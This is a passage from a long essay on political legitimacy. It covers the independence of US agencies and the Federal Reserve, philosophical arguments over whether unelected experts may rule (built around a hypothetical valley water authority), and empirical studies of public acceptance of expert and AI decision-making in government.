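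Cook kept her seat, but her case is not over. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) noted in July that lower courts had yet to establish the facts or decide whether they amount to cause. Trump may also try again to remove her if he gives her notice and a hearing. The justices protected the Federal Reserve's present powers, but did not promise the same for any new regulatory powers that have little to do with monetary policy. A president can also still shape the Federal Reserve by appointing governors to vacant seats.

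Congress could respond to *Slaughter* by taking powers back from the agencies, abolishing them, or requiring more than a bare majority of commissioners to approve a decision. The last option would give members from the other party a veto, but it could prevent the agency from acting and would work only if the president left those members in place.

Gorsuch asked whether Congress would have given the agencies so much power if it had known that presidents would come to control them. Congress delegated that power on the condition that commissioners would be independent, and the Court removed the condition but left the power in place. A president is likely to veto any law that reduces his new control, so Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both houses to undo a delegation it made by simple majority.

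## Can better results alone give anyone the right to decide?

Both sides in *Trump v. Slaughter* agreed that the agencies' power was delegated, and central banks and NICE also received their power from a legislature or a treaty. Because all these bodies have delegated power, we can't use them to test whether good results alone would give them the right to decide. Philosophers therefore use hypothetical cases in which a decision-maker gets the same good results without any delegation.

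Suppose a flood destroys the waterworks in a river valley, and seven engineers rebuild them and go on running them. They decide how to treat the water, what to charge for it and who goes short in a drought. Nobody elected them, no legislature gave them a mandate, and they choose their own successors. Residents can't dismiss them or appeal against their decisions. Yet for forty years, every decision they have made has served the residents at least as well as any alternative would have, counting everyone's interests equally. Before the flood, landowners upstream dammed the river and made the villages below pay them to release the water. The engineers have stopped this.

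One summer the engineers ban garden hoses. Do the residents have a duty to obey, or only a good reason to save water? Tucker's criteria can't settle this, because they are for deciding when a legislature should delegate.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes between evaluating democracy by its outcomes, compared with those of other methods, and evaluating it by qualities of the method itself, such as fairness. Instrumentalists think the right to rule depends only on outcomes, while proceduralists think that how a decision is made also matters.

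### Government as a tool

Arneson (2004), in *Democracy is not intrinsically just*, opens with a line from a play by Bertolt Brecht, that "things belong to people who are good for them". Richard Arneson, a philosopher in San Diego, takes a similar view of political power. Arneson (2019), in *Reconsidering Nondemocratic Political Regimes*, argues roughly as follows:

1. A form of government is a tool, and nobody has a basic right to a share in ruling other people.
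2. We should choose this tool by its consequences, judged by impartial moral principles and compared with those of the available alternatives.
3. So we should set up and maintain whichever form of government would have the best consequences, whether or not it gives everyone a say.

Arneson's main example is five strangers high on a steep mountain slope who have to rope themselves together to get down. Three are experienced mountaineers, and two know nothing about mountains but want everyone to have an equal vote on the route. Arneson sides with the three, even if they use their greater strength to get their way. He thinks nobody has a right to take part in a decision when their involvement makes the decision worse and causes others serious, avoidable harm.

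Arneson then changes the case to meet objections. One is that the great danger may be hiding a weak right to a say, so he makes the slope gentler, and a wrong turn means only broken bones or a night in the cold. Another is that people should accept such rule only in an emergency, so he makes the mountain tall enough that the five spend their lives on it. He still finds no right to vote. He also doesn't think this is paternalism, because the two could be free to go off alone at their own risk, and the three would then be restricting them only to protect the others on the rope. He admits that the mountain is an illustration and not an argument, so it won't persuade readers who react to it differently.

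A second case shows where a duty to obey might come from. A boat full of refugees sinks off a beach. The sunbathers have a duty to help, but only those with lifeguard training can organise a rescue that saves everyone. The others can do their duty only by following the lifeguards' orders. Residents of the valley likewise owe it to their neighbours not to drain the reservoir, but they can't work out separately how much each may use. If the engineers alone can tell them, the residents should obey the engineers.

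Arneson supports democracy on instrumental grounds and doesn't conclude that experts have a right to rule. Experts might make better laws and still produce a worse society, because having the vote may make people more public-spirited and more willing to cooperate. So even a perfect record on water wouldn't prove that the engineers should be in charge, since the valley's residents might get worse at dealing with everything else if they never govern themselves.

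### When another person's judgement serves me better

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz starts with the person who has to obey. Raz (2006), in *The Problem of Authority*, asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. His answer, the service conception of authority, is roughly this:

1. The point of using my own judgement is to do what I have good reason to do.
2. On some matters, I would do this better by following an authority's directives than by judging for myself.
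3. On some of those matters, doing the right thing is more important than deciding for myself.
4. So on those matters, the authority's directives bind me.

Raz uses the example of laws on the safety of medicines. Experts know better than I do which drugs are dangerous, and I am safer still if other people follow the same rules. But if the law served drug companies instead of patients, it might have no authority over me.

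Premise 3 excludes choices that people need to make themselves. In some cultures, a marriage has its value only if the couple chose each other, so a wiser matchmaker couldn't improve it. Raz also distinguishes rules about which drugs are safe from the decision to take one, which we may well feel is ours to make. The engineers might therefore have authority to remove lead from the water but not to add fluoride to protect people's teeth, since adding fluoride comes closer to choosing a treatment for them.

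Where an authority meets these conditions, its directives replace the reasons it had to weigh. A resident who thinks the hose ban unnecessary may argue against it, but her more optimistic estimate of the reservoir does not entitle her to break it. Raz thinks that some of a legitimate authority's directives bind even when they are mistaken. If people obeyed only when they agreed, they would be relying on their own judgement and would lose the benefit of following the authority.

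For Raz, people must also be able to find out that the authority meets the conditions. How much they should investigate depends on the importance of the matter. If a reasonable inquiry wouldn't reveal how good the engineers are, they have no authority. Even an infallible body would therefore fail Raz's test if it kept its records secret. Kirby, in *The Service Conception*, asks whether Raz's account also requires each person to have a reliable belief that the authority qualifies, which would be more demanding.

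Scott Hershovitz argues in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* that Raz's test doesn't capture when a democratic government is legitimate. He also objects that the test doesn't rule out a rational and expert dictator. *The Limits of Razian Authority* treats this as a stronger criticism than the claim that Raz sets no limits on what an authority may order. Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, adds that sound outcomes can't fully explain why democratic decisions bind us. A defender of Raz could reply that real dictators rarely help people to act on their own reasons. But the engineers do, so she would have to either accept that the engineers have authority, at least over matters such as lead, or add another condition to the test.

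*Authority and Expertise* argues that an expert's authority can be justified only as a remedy for other people's unreliability, and only if obeying her doesn't create very similar problems. For example, if the residents judged so badly that they couldn't tell engineers from charlatans, a duty to obey experts wouldn't help them.

### A right to competent rule

The philosopher Jason Brennan argues from the rights of the governed. Brennan (2011), in *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, imagines three juries that convict a defendant. One paid no attention to the trial, one relied on conspiracy theories, and one convicted him because he was a Muslim. Brennan thinks that the defendant has no duty to accept any of these verdicts and that the state may not enforce them. He then extends this to elections:

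1. It is unjust to impose important decisions on people by force if the decision-makers were incompetent or morally unreasonable, or decided in an incompetent or unreasonable way.
2. Elections lead to such decisions, and under universal suffrage voters often choose incompetently.
3. So universal suffrage is unjust, and other things being equal, it would be less unjust to let only competent citizens vote.

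Philosophers use the term "epistocracy" for a system that makes knowledge a legal requirement for political power. Such a system could test that knowledge with an exam on basic social science and the candidates.

Brennan says that most theorists of democracy now doubt that uninformed voters' random errors cancel out in real elections and leave the informed minority to decide. If they did, an electorate could choose well even if most of its members knew little. He also thinks that a vote needs a justification because it gives each citizen power over other people and not only over herself.

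Brennan's argument gives experts less support than it seems to. It is a reason to deny incompetent people power, but it doesn't give competent people a right to it. It also depends on how decisions are made, not only on their results. A doctor who chose a drug by burning animal fat and reading letters in the ashes would wrong her patient even if the drug happened to be right, because she took a reckless risk with his health. Brennan would have the same objection to the engineers if they had drawn their decisions from a hat and been lucky for forty years.

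### Being right and being in charge

In *Democratic Authority*, David Estlund (2007) grants that political questions have better and worse answers and that some people know these answers better than others. But he thinks it is a fallacy to infer that those people should rule: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know which operation you need, but her right to operate comes mainly from your consent.

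Most people have never consented to their government, so Estlund proposes a weaker requirement than consent. A justification for political power must be acceptable to all qualified points of view. Crazy and vicious views don't count, so a racist can't block a law by rejecting equality. But a view can be mistaken and still qualify. Even if the pope knows what God wants, an atheist may reasonably doubt it, and the state may not coerce her for reasons that only a Catholic would accept.

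Estlund doesn't think a fair procedure is enough. Flipping a coin would be fair and much cheaper than an election, but nobody would accept it as a way to make laws. He therefore combines results with procedure, arguing that democratic decisions bind people because democracy does better than chance, and does best among the methods that all qualified views could accept. He compares this to a jury trial, where a guard may not release a prisoner merely because she thinks the jury was wrong. Even a more accurate method could not rightfully replace democracy if people could reasonably doubt its accuracy.

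In *Why Not Epistocracy?* (2003), Estlund examines this question through John Stuart Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes. Aristotle argued that even the wisest few would usually decide better together with others. Mill could accept this argument for wide discussion and still give educated voters more weight. Estlund instead objects that educated people may share a bias that cancels out the benefit of their education. A reasonable suspicion of such a bias is enough for his objection to hold, even without proof.

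Residents could suspect the engineers of such a bias too. The suspicion would be false, since the engineers make no mistakes, but a false view can still qualify. Estlund doesn't say exactly which views do. After forty years of clean water, it would be hard to reasonably doubt that the engineers could remove lead, but easier to doubt that they weighed farmers against fish correctly. So his objection is probably weakest on technical questions whose results anyone can check. Fabienne Peter similarly argues in *Political Authority and Expertise* that for many complex political questions, no sufficiently reliable expertise is available.

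The economist Bryan Caplan defends the experts in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006). He finds "because I know best" a much better answer than "because there are more of us", and suspects that Estlund's requirement comes close to assuming that democracy is right. This suspicion is fair if reasonable doubts count against experts but not against majorities. Estlund can reply that equal votes don't require anyone to accept that another person is wiser. Brennan accepts Estlund's requirement and concedes that a voter exam would violate it, but he thinks incompetent rule is a greater injustice.

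### Living as equals

Thomas Christiano, in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), starts from the idea that everyone's interests matter equally. People disagree about how to advance those interests, and each person's judgement is biased towards the life she knows. Christiano therefore thinks justice has to be public, meaning that people must be able to see that society treats them as equals. While they disagree about the laws, they can see this only if each has an equal say. If one group decides for everyone, the others have reason to think their judgement and interests count for less.

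An instrumentalist can reply that good results are visible too, since every household can compare its share of water with its neighbours'. Equal votes also don't guarantee equal treatment. Arneson describes a society like mid-twentieth-century Northern Ireland, where a permanent Protestant majority passes laws to keep Catholics down but leaves them all their political rights. Christiano can answer that a majority loses its authority when it denies people basic equality. On visibility, he can reply that comparing shares does little to show whether the results are good when residents disagree about what a fair share is.

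Niko Kolodny, in *Rule Over None II* (2014), thinks social hierarchy is bad in itself, whether some people have more power or authority than others or receive more of the regard that everyone is due. He thinks it is less bad, or perhaps not bad at all, if everyone has equal influence over the decisions that regulate it. Influence is equal even when nobody has any, so if a lottery that nobody controlled settled every question, nobody would be anyone's inferior. Kolodny's objection to the engineers is that seven residents have power over all the rest.

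Arneson replies that an undemocratic government could still produce the most equal society available. One powerful ruler might keep everyone else on equal terms with one another, while an elected government might support a rigid class system. He adds that distant hierarchy differs from having a boss in one's private life. Legislators who pass laws he dislikes don't make him feel bullied, mainly because he never meets them. That reason is weaker in a small community, where people are more likely to meet those who govern them.

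Instrumentalists can also reply to Christiano and Kolodny that democracies already accept unequal power. Judges strike down laws that elected majorities passed, and central bankers raise interest rates knowing that some people will lose their jobs. If people need an equal say in every decision, these institutions are unjust. The usual answer is that citizens acting as equals gave these officials their powers and can take them back. This is convincing for the Bank of England but less so for the European Central Bank, whose mandate no single electorate can change. So people can apparently live as equals without an equal say in each decision. But these institutions also have mandates, so they aren't evidence that good results would be enough without a mandate.

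### Depending on someone's goodwill

Philip Pettit, a political philosopher in the republican tradition, thinks people are unfree if their choices depend on someone else's goodwill. You are free to do something only if you could do it whatever you preferred and whatever anyone else wanted you to do. A slave with a kind master is therefore still unfree. Arneson gives the example of a troll under a bridge who could stop you from crossing but, as everyone knows, never will. On Pettit's view, the troll still dominates you. The engineers are in a similar position because they could cut off a village's water, although they never would.

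Pettit's remedy is a democracy in which people can deliberate about decisions and contest them. He argues that a government's power over its citizens isn't domination if they share control of it.

Arneson finds this definition hard to reconcile with another of Pettit's tests, whether people can look one another in the eye without reason for fear or deference. You could do that with the harmless troll, who would find it odd if you bowed to him. Arneson also distinguishes holding a power from abusing it. The landowners upstream abused theirs by withholding water. If an unelected body were the only one that could stop them, someone who wanted to reduce domination might have reason to support it.

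This reply assumes, as Arneson states, that no elected body could have restrained the landowners. It also assumes that the engineers' goodwill is certain. In a real valley, residents would want some control over the engineers, partly to make sure they stayed kind.

### Trusting experts and giving up control

Cristina Lafont, in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), objects to blind deference, by which she means obeying whatever others decide while having no control over them. Trusting a doctor isn't blind if you can question her and switch to another. Lafont also argues that experts can't improve a society by going around its citizens, because most policies work only if people understand them and do their part, so even the best drought plan will fail if residents water their gardens at night.

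An instrumentalist could reply that the engineers' record gives residents a good reason to trust them, so their deference isn't blind. Instrumentalists also already take cooperation into account, because it affects results. This answers part of Lafont's objection, but even residents with good reason to trust the engineers have no way to get a decision changed if they come to disagree with it.

Robert Dahl discussed guardianship, his term for rule by a specially qualified minority, in *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989). According to *On the Legitimacy of Democratic Government*, its defenders want rulers who know the right aims, have the skill to achieve them and are disposed to do so. Dahl doubted that anyone could reliably find such people. Technical experts often know little about the right aims, major policies involve uncertain risks that somebody has to weigh, and power tends to corrupt.

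The case assumes that none of these problems arise, which leaves Dahl's distinction between delegating a decision and giving up control of it. A patient who follows her doctor's advice has delegated, since she can still refuse treatment, but the residents cannot overrule the engineers. The best instrumentalist reply is that a patient who ignores good advice mainly harms herself, while residents who overrule the engineers may poison their neighbours. Dahl's analogy therefore supports keeping control over one's own treatment more strongly than over other people's water.

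### Who decides what counts as better?

All these arguments allow that the engineers' decisions really are the best ones. That assumption hides a problem, which a drought makes clear. Households in the valley normally use 60 million litres a day and farms 40 million, but now the reservoir can supply only 80 million. The engineers could:

- cut everyone's supply by a fifth;
- spare households and cut the farms' supply by half;
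- take the missing 20 million litres from the river and kill most of its trout.

If the engineers are infallible only about the effects of each plan, they don't yet know which plan is best. They can predict the lost harvests, the price of food and the number of dead fish, but they can't work out from those predictions how many orchards a river full of trout is worth.

Claudia Schrag Sternberg, who studies arguments about the European Union's legitimacy, argues that any claim to output legitimacy depends on first settling what people need and which needs come first, and that in a democracy people do this through politics. *On the concept of a non-electoral democracy* (Spitz, 2023) describes a similar argument by critics of unelected European bodies. They say that elections both record people's preferences and help form them, because people debate and compare the options. Even a perfectly accurate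 survey taken before the debate might therefore measure opinions that people would later give up.

Instrumentalists have three possible replies. One is that there may be a correct way to weigh farmers against trout even if people disagree about it, and infallible engineers would know it. Arneson leaves the standard for good results open and requires only that it be impartial and correct. This preserves the idea of an infallible authority, but residents would have no agreed way to check that the engineers were infallible. On Raz's account, authority that people can't recognise doesn't bind them.

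Another reply is that the engineers could ask the residents what they care about and then find the best way to achieve it. Residents would then have a part in the decision, so anyone who gives this reply concedes that results can't completely replace participation.

Bennett (2017), in *Democracy and its relationship with the market*, offers a third reply. He judges a political system by its tendency to make good decisions, but doesn't choose between rival views of justice. In practice, he favours systems that make decision-makers better informed and morally better motivated. With this approach we don't have to rank orchards and trout, but we also can't claim that the engineers' record proves them right, because we would be judging them by how they decide.

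In *The Rule of the Many* (1996), Christiano proposed that citizens choose the aims of society and that officials and experts find the means. In the valley, residents could vote to protect drinking water first, then jobs and then the river, and leave the pumps to the engineers. An inflation target works in roughly the same way and has the same weakness. The engineers can't tell from a ranking how many jobs the residents would give up to save the river, so they would need to return to the residents whenever a choice of means raised a new question about aims.

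### Verdicts on the water authority

The table applies each theory to the engineers, assuming they are infallible, including about how to weigh the residents' interests. Most of the philosophers didn't discuss such a case, so the entries are inferences from their views.

| Philosopher | May the engineers rule the valley's water? | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| **Arneson** | Yes, if no other arrangement would have better results overall | Evidence that voting improves life in the valley by more than it harms the water supply |
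| **Raz** | Yes on lead and hoses, but perhaps not on fluoride | Secret records, which would stop people from recognising the engineers' authority |
| **Brennan** | He has no objection if they reason competently, but this doesn't give them a right to rule | Evidence that they were merely lucky |
| **Estlund** | No, if anyone can reasonably doubt that they know best | A record so clear that only unreasonable people could doubt it |
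| **Christiano** | No, because residents have no equal say over the aims | A vote on the aims, with the engineers choosing the means |
| **Kolodny** | No, because seven residents rank above the others | Equal influence for everyone over what the engineers may do |
| **Pettit** | No, because residents depend on the engineers' goodwill | Shared control and a way to contest decisions |
| **Lafont** | No, because residents must obey without any control | A right to demand reasons and get decisions changed |
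| **Dahl** | No, because residents have given up final control | A delegation that they can withdraw |

Most of the objections would be much weaker if residents elected a council that could overrule or dismiss the engineers. But suppose the council overrules them once every ten years, always wrongly, and each time 200 people fall ill. Arneson would abolish it unless its benefits outweighed the illness. Christiano, Kolodny and Pettit could reply that equality or freedom is worth some illness, but their principles don't determine how much, and few people would defend the council if each mistake killed thousands.

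How much harm the council does depends on whether residents can recognise good engineers. If they can, and vote accordingly, the council will almost never overrule the engineers, so keeping it does very little harm. If even a careful inquiry couldn't show residents how good the engineers are, the council may do real harm, but then the engineers have no authority under Raz's argument. The case for ruling without a council is strongest between these extremes, when residents could find out that the engineers are right but don't bother to, and their votes affect the water their neighbours drink.

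## Do citizens accept good results in place of a say?

Philosophers disagree about whether the valley's residents should obey the engineers. Researchers have used surveys and experiments to study perceived legitimacy, which is the separate question of whether real people would accept such rulers.

The American political scientists John Hibbing and Elizabeth Theiss-Morse would expect people to accept good results quite readily. In *Stealth Democracy* (2002), they argue that most citizens find political decision-making tedious and see no reason to take part as long as they get what they want and nobody is fooling them. Strebel, Kübler and Marcinkowski draw two testable claims from this in *Why it's not just about the outcome*, that people care mainly about results and that they want a say only when results are bad. Experiments support the first claim better than the second.

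### Getting the outcome you wanted

Arnesen (2017), in *Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability*, ran two survey experiments with the general public. According to Engel, Mittone and Morreale's *Outcomes or participation* (2023), a large sum of money would go either to one participant, chosen by raffle, or to a charity. Arnesen told some people that they had a say in the choice. He then told people at random that the decision had favoured either the raffle or the charity, and asked how acceptable they found it.

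In Arnesen's survey, people who got the outcome they preferred found the decision much more acceptable than people who didn't. Having a say generally made no difference. Arnesen takes this as support for stealth democracy, but respondents only read that they had a say, which is not much like voting after a campaign or arguing at a meeting.

A favourable outcome in Arnesen's sense is one the person wanted, whereas output legitimacy depends on how well a decision serves the common interest. Someone who hoped to win the raffle might find the donation unacceptable even if it served that interest better. The experiment therefore shows that people like decisions that go their way, but not that they would defer to a body that served everyone well and sometimes decided against them.

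Peter Esaiasson and colleagues have found evidence on both sides. In a series of their studies, summarised by Engel and colleagues, people read short descriptions of political decisions. Their acceptance depended most on how a decision affected them personally, whatever the procedure. In an earlier experiment, school classes had to choose between spending money on themselves and giving it to charity. The method ranged from a joint decision by the whole class to a lottery, and pupils rated direct participation as the fairest. These findings are compatible, because a pupil can think a vote was fair and still be unhappy with the result.

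### Elected members or a smaller overrun

In *The importance of input and output legitimacy in democratic governance* (2019), Strebel, Kübler and Marcinkowski tested results against representation by surveying 5,000 people in eight metropolitan areas of France, Germany, Switzerland and Britain. Respondents imagined that their region was building an underground line and made three choices, each between two commissions that might run the project. The commissions varied at random in five respects, including who sat on them, whether their documents were public and how far they would exceed the budget.

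Overspending influenced respondents most. They were almost 20 percentage points more likely to choose a commission that overspent by at most 10% than one that overspent by 20–30%. They also preferred directly elected members to independent experts or delegates from local governments, and open proceedings to closed ones, but these preferences were weaker. On average, respondents would therefore have chosen an expert commission with a small overrun over an elected one with a large overrun.

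This supports the claim that people care mainly about results. But if they wanted a say only when results were bad, respondents would have cared more about who sat on a commission when it overspent badly, and Strebel and colleagues found no evidence that they did. Respondents did care more about the members when the commission could carry out its decisions without approval from local authorities. Majone's German Cartel Office had a minister who could overrule it, and people seem to want a similar check however well a body performs.

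The experiment has two limits that matter for expert bodies. Respondents learned how far each commission would overspend, which people choosing a real commission can't know. Without that knowledge, people might rely more on who the members are. The experiment also measured a preference for elected representatives, and people can want those without wanting to take part themselves.

### Voting for a road

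In *Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods*, Olken (2010) tested what happens when people actually vote. He studied 49 Indonesian villages applying for money from a national development programme, and chose at random how each village would pick its proposals. Some held the usual meetings, attended mostly by officials, neighbourhood heads and representatives of village groups. In the others, every adult could vote. About 80% did, roughly twenty times as many as usually came to the meetings, according to MIT News. Each village proposed a general project, such as a road or an irrigation system, and one chosen only by women.

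Voting did not change which types of general project the villages chose. It shifted the women's projects towards poorer hamlets, but also brought the types of project closer to what the village elite wanted. These changes were modest and partly conflicting, so we might expect villagers to have been about equally satisfied with or without a vote.

In fact, villagers who could vote were much more satisfied. Across both kinds of project:

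- 21 percentage points more of them said that the choice matched their wishes;
- 18 points more expected to benefit personally;
- 13 points more were satisfied with the programme overall;
- 17 points more said they would contribute labour, money or food to the construction.

Olken gives good reasons for attributing the higher satisfaction to the voting. The differences remained when he accounted for the type of project, its location and how well it matched each person's preferences. Satisfaction with each project rose only among the people who could vote on it, which meant both men and women for the general project and only women for the women's project. Villagers' opinions of the village head and of Indonesia's president did not change, so voting had not simply made them feel better about government in general.

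Another explanation is that the winners compensated the losers. One village head persuaded people in one hamlet to vote for another hamlet's project by promising to lobby for a road for them later. But Olken found no systematic evidence of such deals.

Villagers who had been able to vote expected more personal benefit from the same kinds of project. Participation can therefore improve how people judge results, which makes it harder to treat participation and results as rival sources of legitimacy. But Olken surveyed the villagers before construction, when they could only judge a proposal. Their goodwill might not have lasted if, for example, a new road had washed away in the first rainy season.

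In a longer-running experiment in Sierra Leone, residents took part in participatory budgeting, in which citizens help decide how a government spends money. The IGC, a research centre for economic growth, reports that the resulting gains in legitimacy lasted for months among both supporters and opponents of the mayor's party. People's views of the city council's efficiency and honesty improved most once they had seen it deliver the promised services. Having a say and seeing good results therefore appear to have reinforced each other.

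However, *Participation, legitimacy and fiscal capacity in weak states* reports that participation had no overall effect on tax compliance, because it made supporters of the governing party more willing to pay and other people less willing. This is a problem for legitimacy in Scharpf's sense, which is supposed to secure compliance from people who dislike the government's policies. Paying tax costs people money, whereas saying in a survey that the government is legitimate does not.

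### Do people want influence for its own sake?

Good results can replace a say more easily if people want the say only to get good results. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, developed a method to separate this motive from wanting to decide for its own sake. Suppose you would rather keep a decision that earns you £10 than hand it to somebody whose choice would earn you £11. The £1 you give up measures what making the decision is worth to you apart from its results. Bartling and colleagues found that a large majority of their subjects valued decisions in this way.

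The explanation of why managers like power and some people prefer self-employment is plausible, but it may not apply to voting, because a voter has only a tiny share of a decision while a manager controls all of it. Someone might pay to keep running her own shop and still care very little about casting one vote among a million.

Engel and colleagues studied shared decisions in a laboratory in Trento, Italy. Each of the 98 participants, mostly students, could earn 100 units of money by moving sliders on a screen. They were then asked to pay a tax of 30 units, but nobody checked whether they did, and there was no penalty for paying nothing. The money would go to one or more of ten public organisations. Almost everyone was happy to support the Red Cross or the local hospital, but few wanted to support the army or the tax authority.

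Participants said how much tax they would pay under each of four methods of choosing the recipients.

| Method | Who receives the money | Average tax paid |
|---|---|---|
| **Imposed** | One organisation drawn at random | 4.3 |
| **Winner takes all** | The organisation that most participants accept | 8.2 |
| **Gold, silver, bronze** | The top three, which get a half, a third and a sixth | 10.9 |
| **Proportional** | Every organisation in proportion to its support | 11.5 |

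Influence roughly doubled tax payments, and more than doubled them where minorities could also direct some of the money. Participants were also willing to give up an average of between 4.3 and 4.9 units of their own money, worth less than 30 euro cents, to escape the random draw.

Most of this willingness to pay seems to have come from participants expecting the vote to go their way. Participants guessed which three organisations would be most popular. For each of those three that a participant accepted herself, she offered about 1.4 units more to avoid the random draw. Someone who accepted none of them would have offered about 1.1 units, which is too little to distinguish from zero with so few participants.

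Engel and colleagues also report a smaller effect of influence that does not depend on getting the preferred result. They point out that the differences in tax between the four methods stay exactly the same after they control for how many of the likely winners a participant accepted. But this control could not have changed the differences, because every participant stated a payment for all four methods and the number of likely winners she accepted was the same for each.

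In another, more informative calculation, they estimate that even someone who accepted none of the ten organisations would pay 4 to 5 units more if participants had influence. But the average participant accepted about six, so this estimate describes people who were rare or absent in the experiment. Leaving the random draw also made the money more likely to go to the hospital than to the tax authority. The evidence that people want influence for its own sake is therefore weaker here than in Bartling and colleagues' experiment.

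In *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a paper from the Max Planck Institute in Bonn, Engel (2026) leaves out the smaller effect. Engel now describes the result as showing that participants sought input legitimacy as "a technology to achieve output legitimacy". This fairly describes what they were willing to pay for influence, but it goes further than the original paper, which concluded that people also value participation as such.

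If people want influence mainly to get the results they prefer, they would lose most of their reason to want it once a body reliably delivered those results. But no body could do that for everyone, because their preferences conflict. A participant who wanted to support the army would have been disappointed by any method that followed the majority, and even a perfectly accurate expert could not have given all of the money to both the army and the hospital.

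### Different kinds of say

The clearest disagreement is between Arnesen, who found that having a say hardly mattered, and Olken, who found that it mattered a great deal. The kind of say probably explains much of the difference. Arnesen's respondents read that they had a say, while Olken's villagers voted at a polling station on projects their neighbours had proposed. The villagers may also have discussed the choice with people who would use the road.

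The studies also measure different things. Arnesen asked people whether one decision was acceptable after telling them how it had turned out. Strebel and colleagues asked which institution people would choose in advance. It makes sense to care more about the procedure before you know whether you will win. Someone may want elected members to protect her against decisions she would hate, but afterwards judge each decision by whether she likes it.

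Findings on tax depend heavily on what is measured. *Voice and Punishment*, a survey experiment in 50 countries, found that people said they were more willing to pay tax after they could tell the government how to spend it. Students in Trento paid more when they had influence, but people in Sierra Leone did not. The recipients in Trento were unconnected to party politics, and nobody had to help a government they had voted against.

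Together, these experiments suggest that most people would trade some influence for clearly better results. None of them offered participants the choice to give up all their influence, so they are not evidence that people would do so.

### When an AI system divides the budget

In *With AI through the energy crisis*, Lünich, Roth and Starke (2026) build on an experiment that two of them ran in April 2019 and published in 2020. The experiment was an early test of how AI affects input, throughput and output legitimacy together. 572 members of a German volunteer panel read about the European Union's annual budget and saw how the money was divided. One group read that EU politicians made the decision, another that an AI system made it alone, using all available data to get the best result, and a third that politicians chose from the AI's proposals.

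The table shows how the two arrangements with AI compared with politicians deciding alone, in points on a five-point scale.

| | Politicians choose from AI proposals | AI decides alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Input:** people like me could influence the decision | −0.26 | −0.49 |
| **Throughput:** the process was fair and appropriate | No clear difference | −0.35 |
| **Output:** the decision will achieve its goals | No clear difference | −0.22 |
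| **Output:** I accept the decision | No clear difference | −0.35 |

Respondents thought politicians would achieve the goals better than an AI, although the budget was identical and they were told the results would be optimal. The researchers had expected the opposite. The AI therefore lost input legitimacy without gaining output legitimacy. The politicians scored only 1.9 out of 5 on input legitimacy, and the AI scored even lower.

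The panel was not representative of Germany, since 59% of participants had been to university. People may also dislike the idea of a machine dividing up a whole budget but accept one for a narrower task.

The later experiment, run in the summer of 2022, looked at a narrower task, choosing sites for wind turbines. It used quotas to match its 1,205 German participants to the country's population. Half read that an AI proposed the sites, using technical data and data on how far local people would accept a turbine. The other half read that a council of citizens proposed them. In both cases, officials at the regional planning authority had to approve the proposals.

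The citizens' council scored 0.23 points higher than the AI on input legitimacy, again on a five-point scale. The two did not differ detectably in how fair people found the process, whether people thought it would achieve its goals, or whether they accepted the decision. The gap in input legitimacy may have little to do with AI, because citizens' councils are unusual in German planning and respondents were comparing the AI with an especially participatory procedure. Lünich and colleagues point out that the gap might have been smaller if ordinary officials had proposed the sites.

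Attitudes to wind power predicted acceptance of the decision far better than the procedure did. Respondents who liked wind power also rated the process as fairer, whether it involved an AI or a council. This resembles Arnesen's finding and is a reason for caution about surveys on AI, because someone who calls an algorithm's decision unfair may mainly dislike what it decided.

Half of the respondents also read a quotation from Germany's economics minister that presented energy as a weapon. Reading it didn't make the AI more acceptable to them, though the war in Ukraine was already so prominent that one more reminder may have had little effect.

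### What human approval adds

In the 2019 experiment, people accepted an AI that proposed budgets much more readily than one that decided alone. *Trust in artificial intelligence* (Orbán and Stefkovics, 2025) found a similar pattern among 2,100 Hungarians asked about decisions in medicine, hiring, transport and financial investment. Respondents trusted decisions with human involvement more than automated ones, except in financial investment. People who understood AI well or worried little about privacy were less sceptical of automated decisions.

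*AI in the Public Eye* reports a child welfare experiment in which 932 Finnish civil servants judged how an authority assesses what help a child needs. They considered the procedure considerably more legitimate both when humans were involved and when the authority was open about using an algorithm. The researchers expected ordinary citizens to be more reluctant than civil servants to leave such decisions to an algorithm.

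These findings suggest that having an official approve AI decisions can make them acceptable to citizens. But a respondent who reads that an official approves each decision doesn't learn whether the official understands it, has time to check it or ever says no. People tend to accept what a computer recommends, and an office with few staff may have little choice. If officials approve everything, the procedure is hardly different from one in which the AI decides alone, but citizens would still see it as having the legitimacy of human control.

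None of these experiments varied the AI's accuracy. Respondents were not told, for example, that one system made mistakes in 10% of cases and another in 0.1%. So we know that people prefer some human involvement when the AI's accuracy is left vague, but not how many more mistakes they would accept to keep a human involved. The closest evidence comes from Strebel and colleagues' study of commissions, whose performance did vary. Better results did not make people care less about who was in charge, but all the decision-makers in that study were human.

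### More trust and less control

In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) varied what people knew about the drawbacks of using AI. They start from principal-agent theory, which studies what happens when one party, the principal, gives a task to another, the agent, whom it cannot fully supervise. A legislature is the principal when it delegates to a central bank. When a government gives work to an AI system, officials are the immediate principals and citizens the ultimate ones.

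The theory usually worries that agents will pursue their own interests. Wuttke and colleagues think that delegation to AI is risky even if the system has no interests, since it can still depart from what the government wanted because of biased data or a badly specified goal. They identify three tensions:

- **Assessability.** Officials and citizens may be unable to understand how the system reaches its decisions, so they can't easily tell whether it is doing what they want.
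- **Dependency.** As the system takes over, the government loses staff who know how to do the work. Taking the task back becomes slow and expensive, even if the system performs badly or the public changes its mind.
- **Contestability.** People may have no effective way to challenge a decision, either because no procedure exists or because the officials who hear appeals rely on the system themselves.

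Wuttke and colleagues fear that these tensions could lead to "failure by success". A government introduces AI for routine work, which becomes faster and cheaper. The government grows more popular as a result, so it uses AI more widely. People notice only later that nobody can explain the decisions, overturn them or do the work without the system. By then, the government has lost much of its ability to change course, and people blame it for that. Downey has a similar worry about parliaments that forget how to make monetary policy, but in Wuttke and colleagues' scenario the early success causes the problem.

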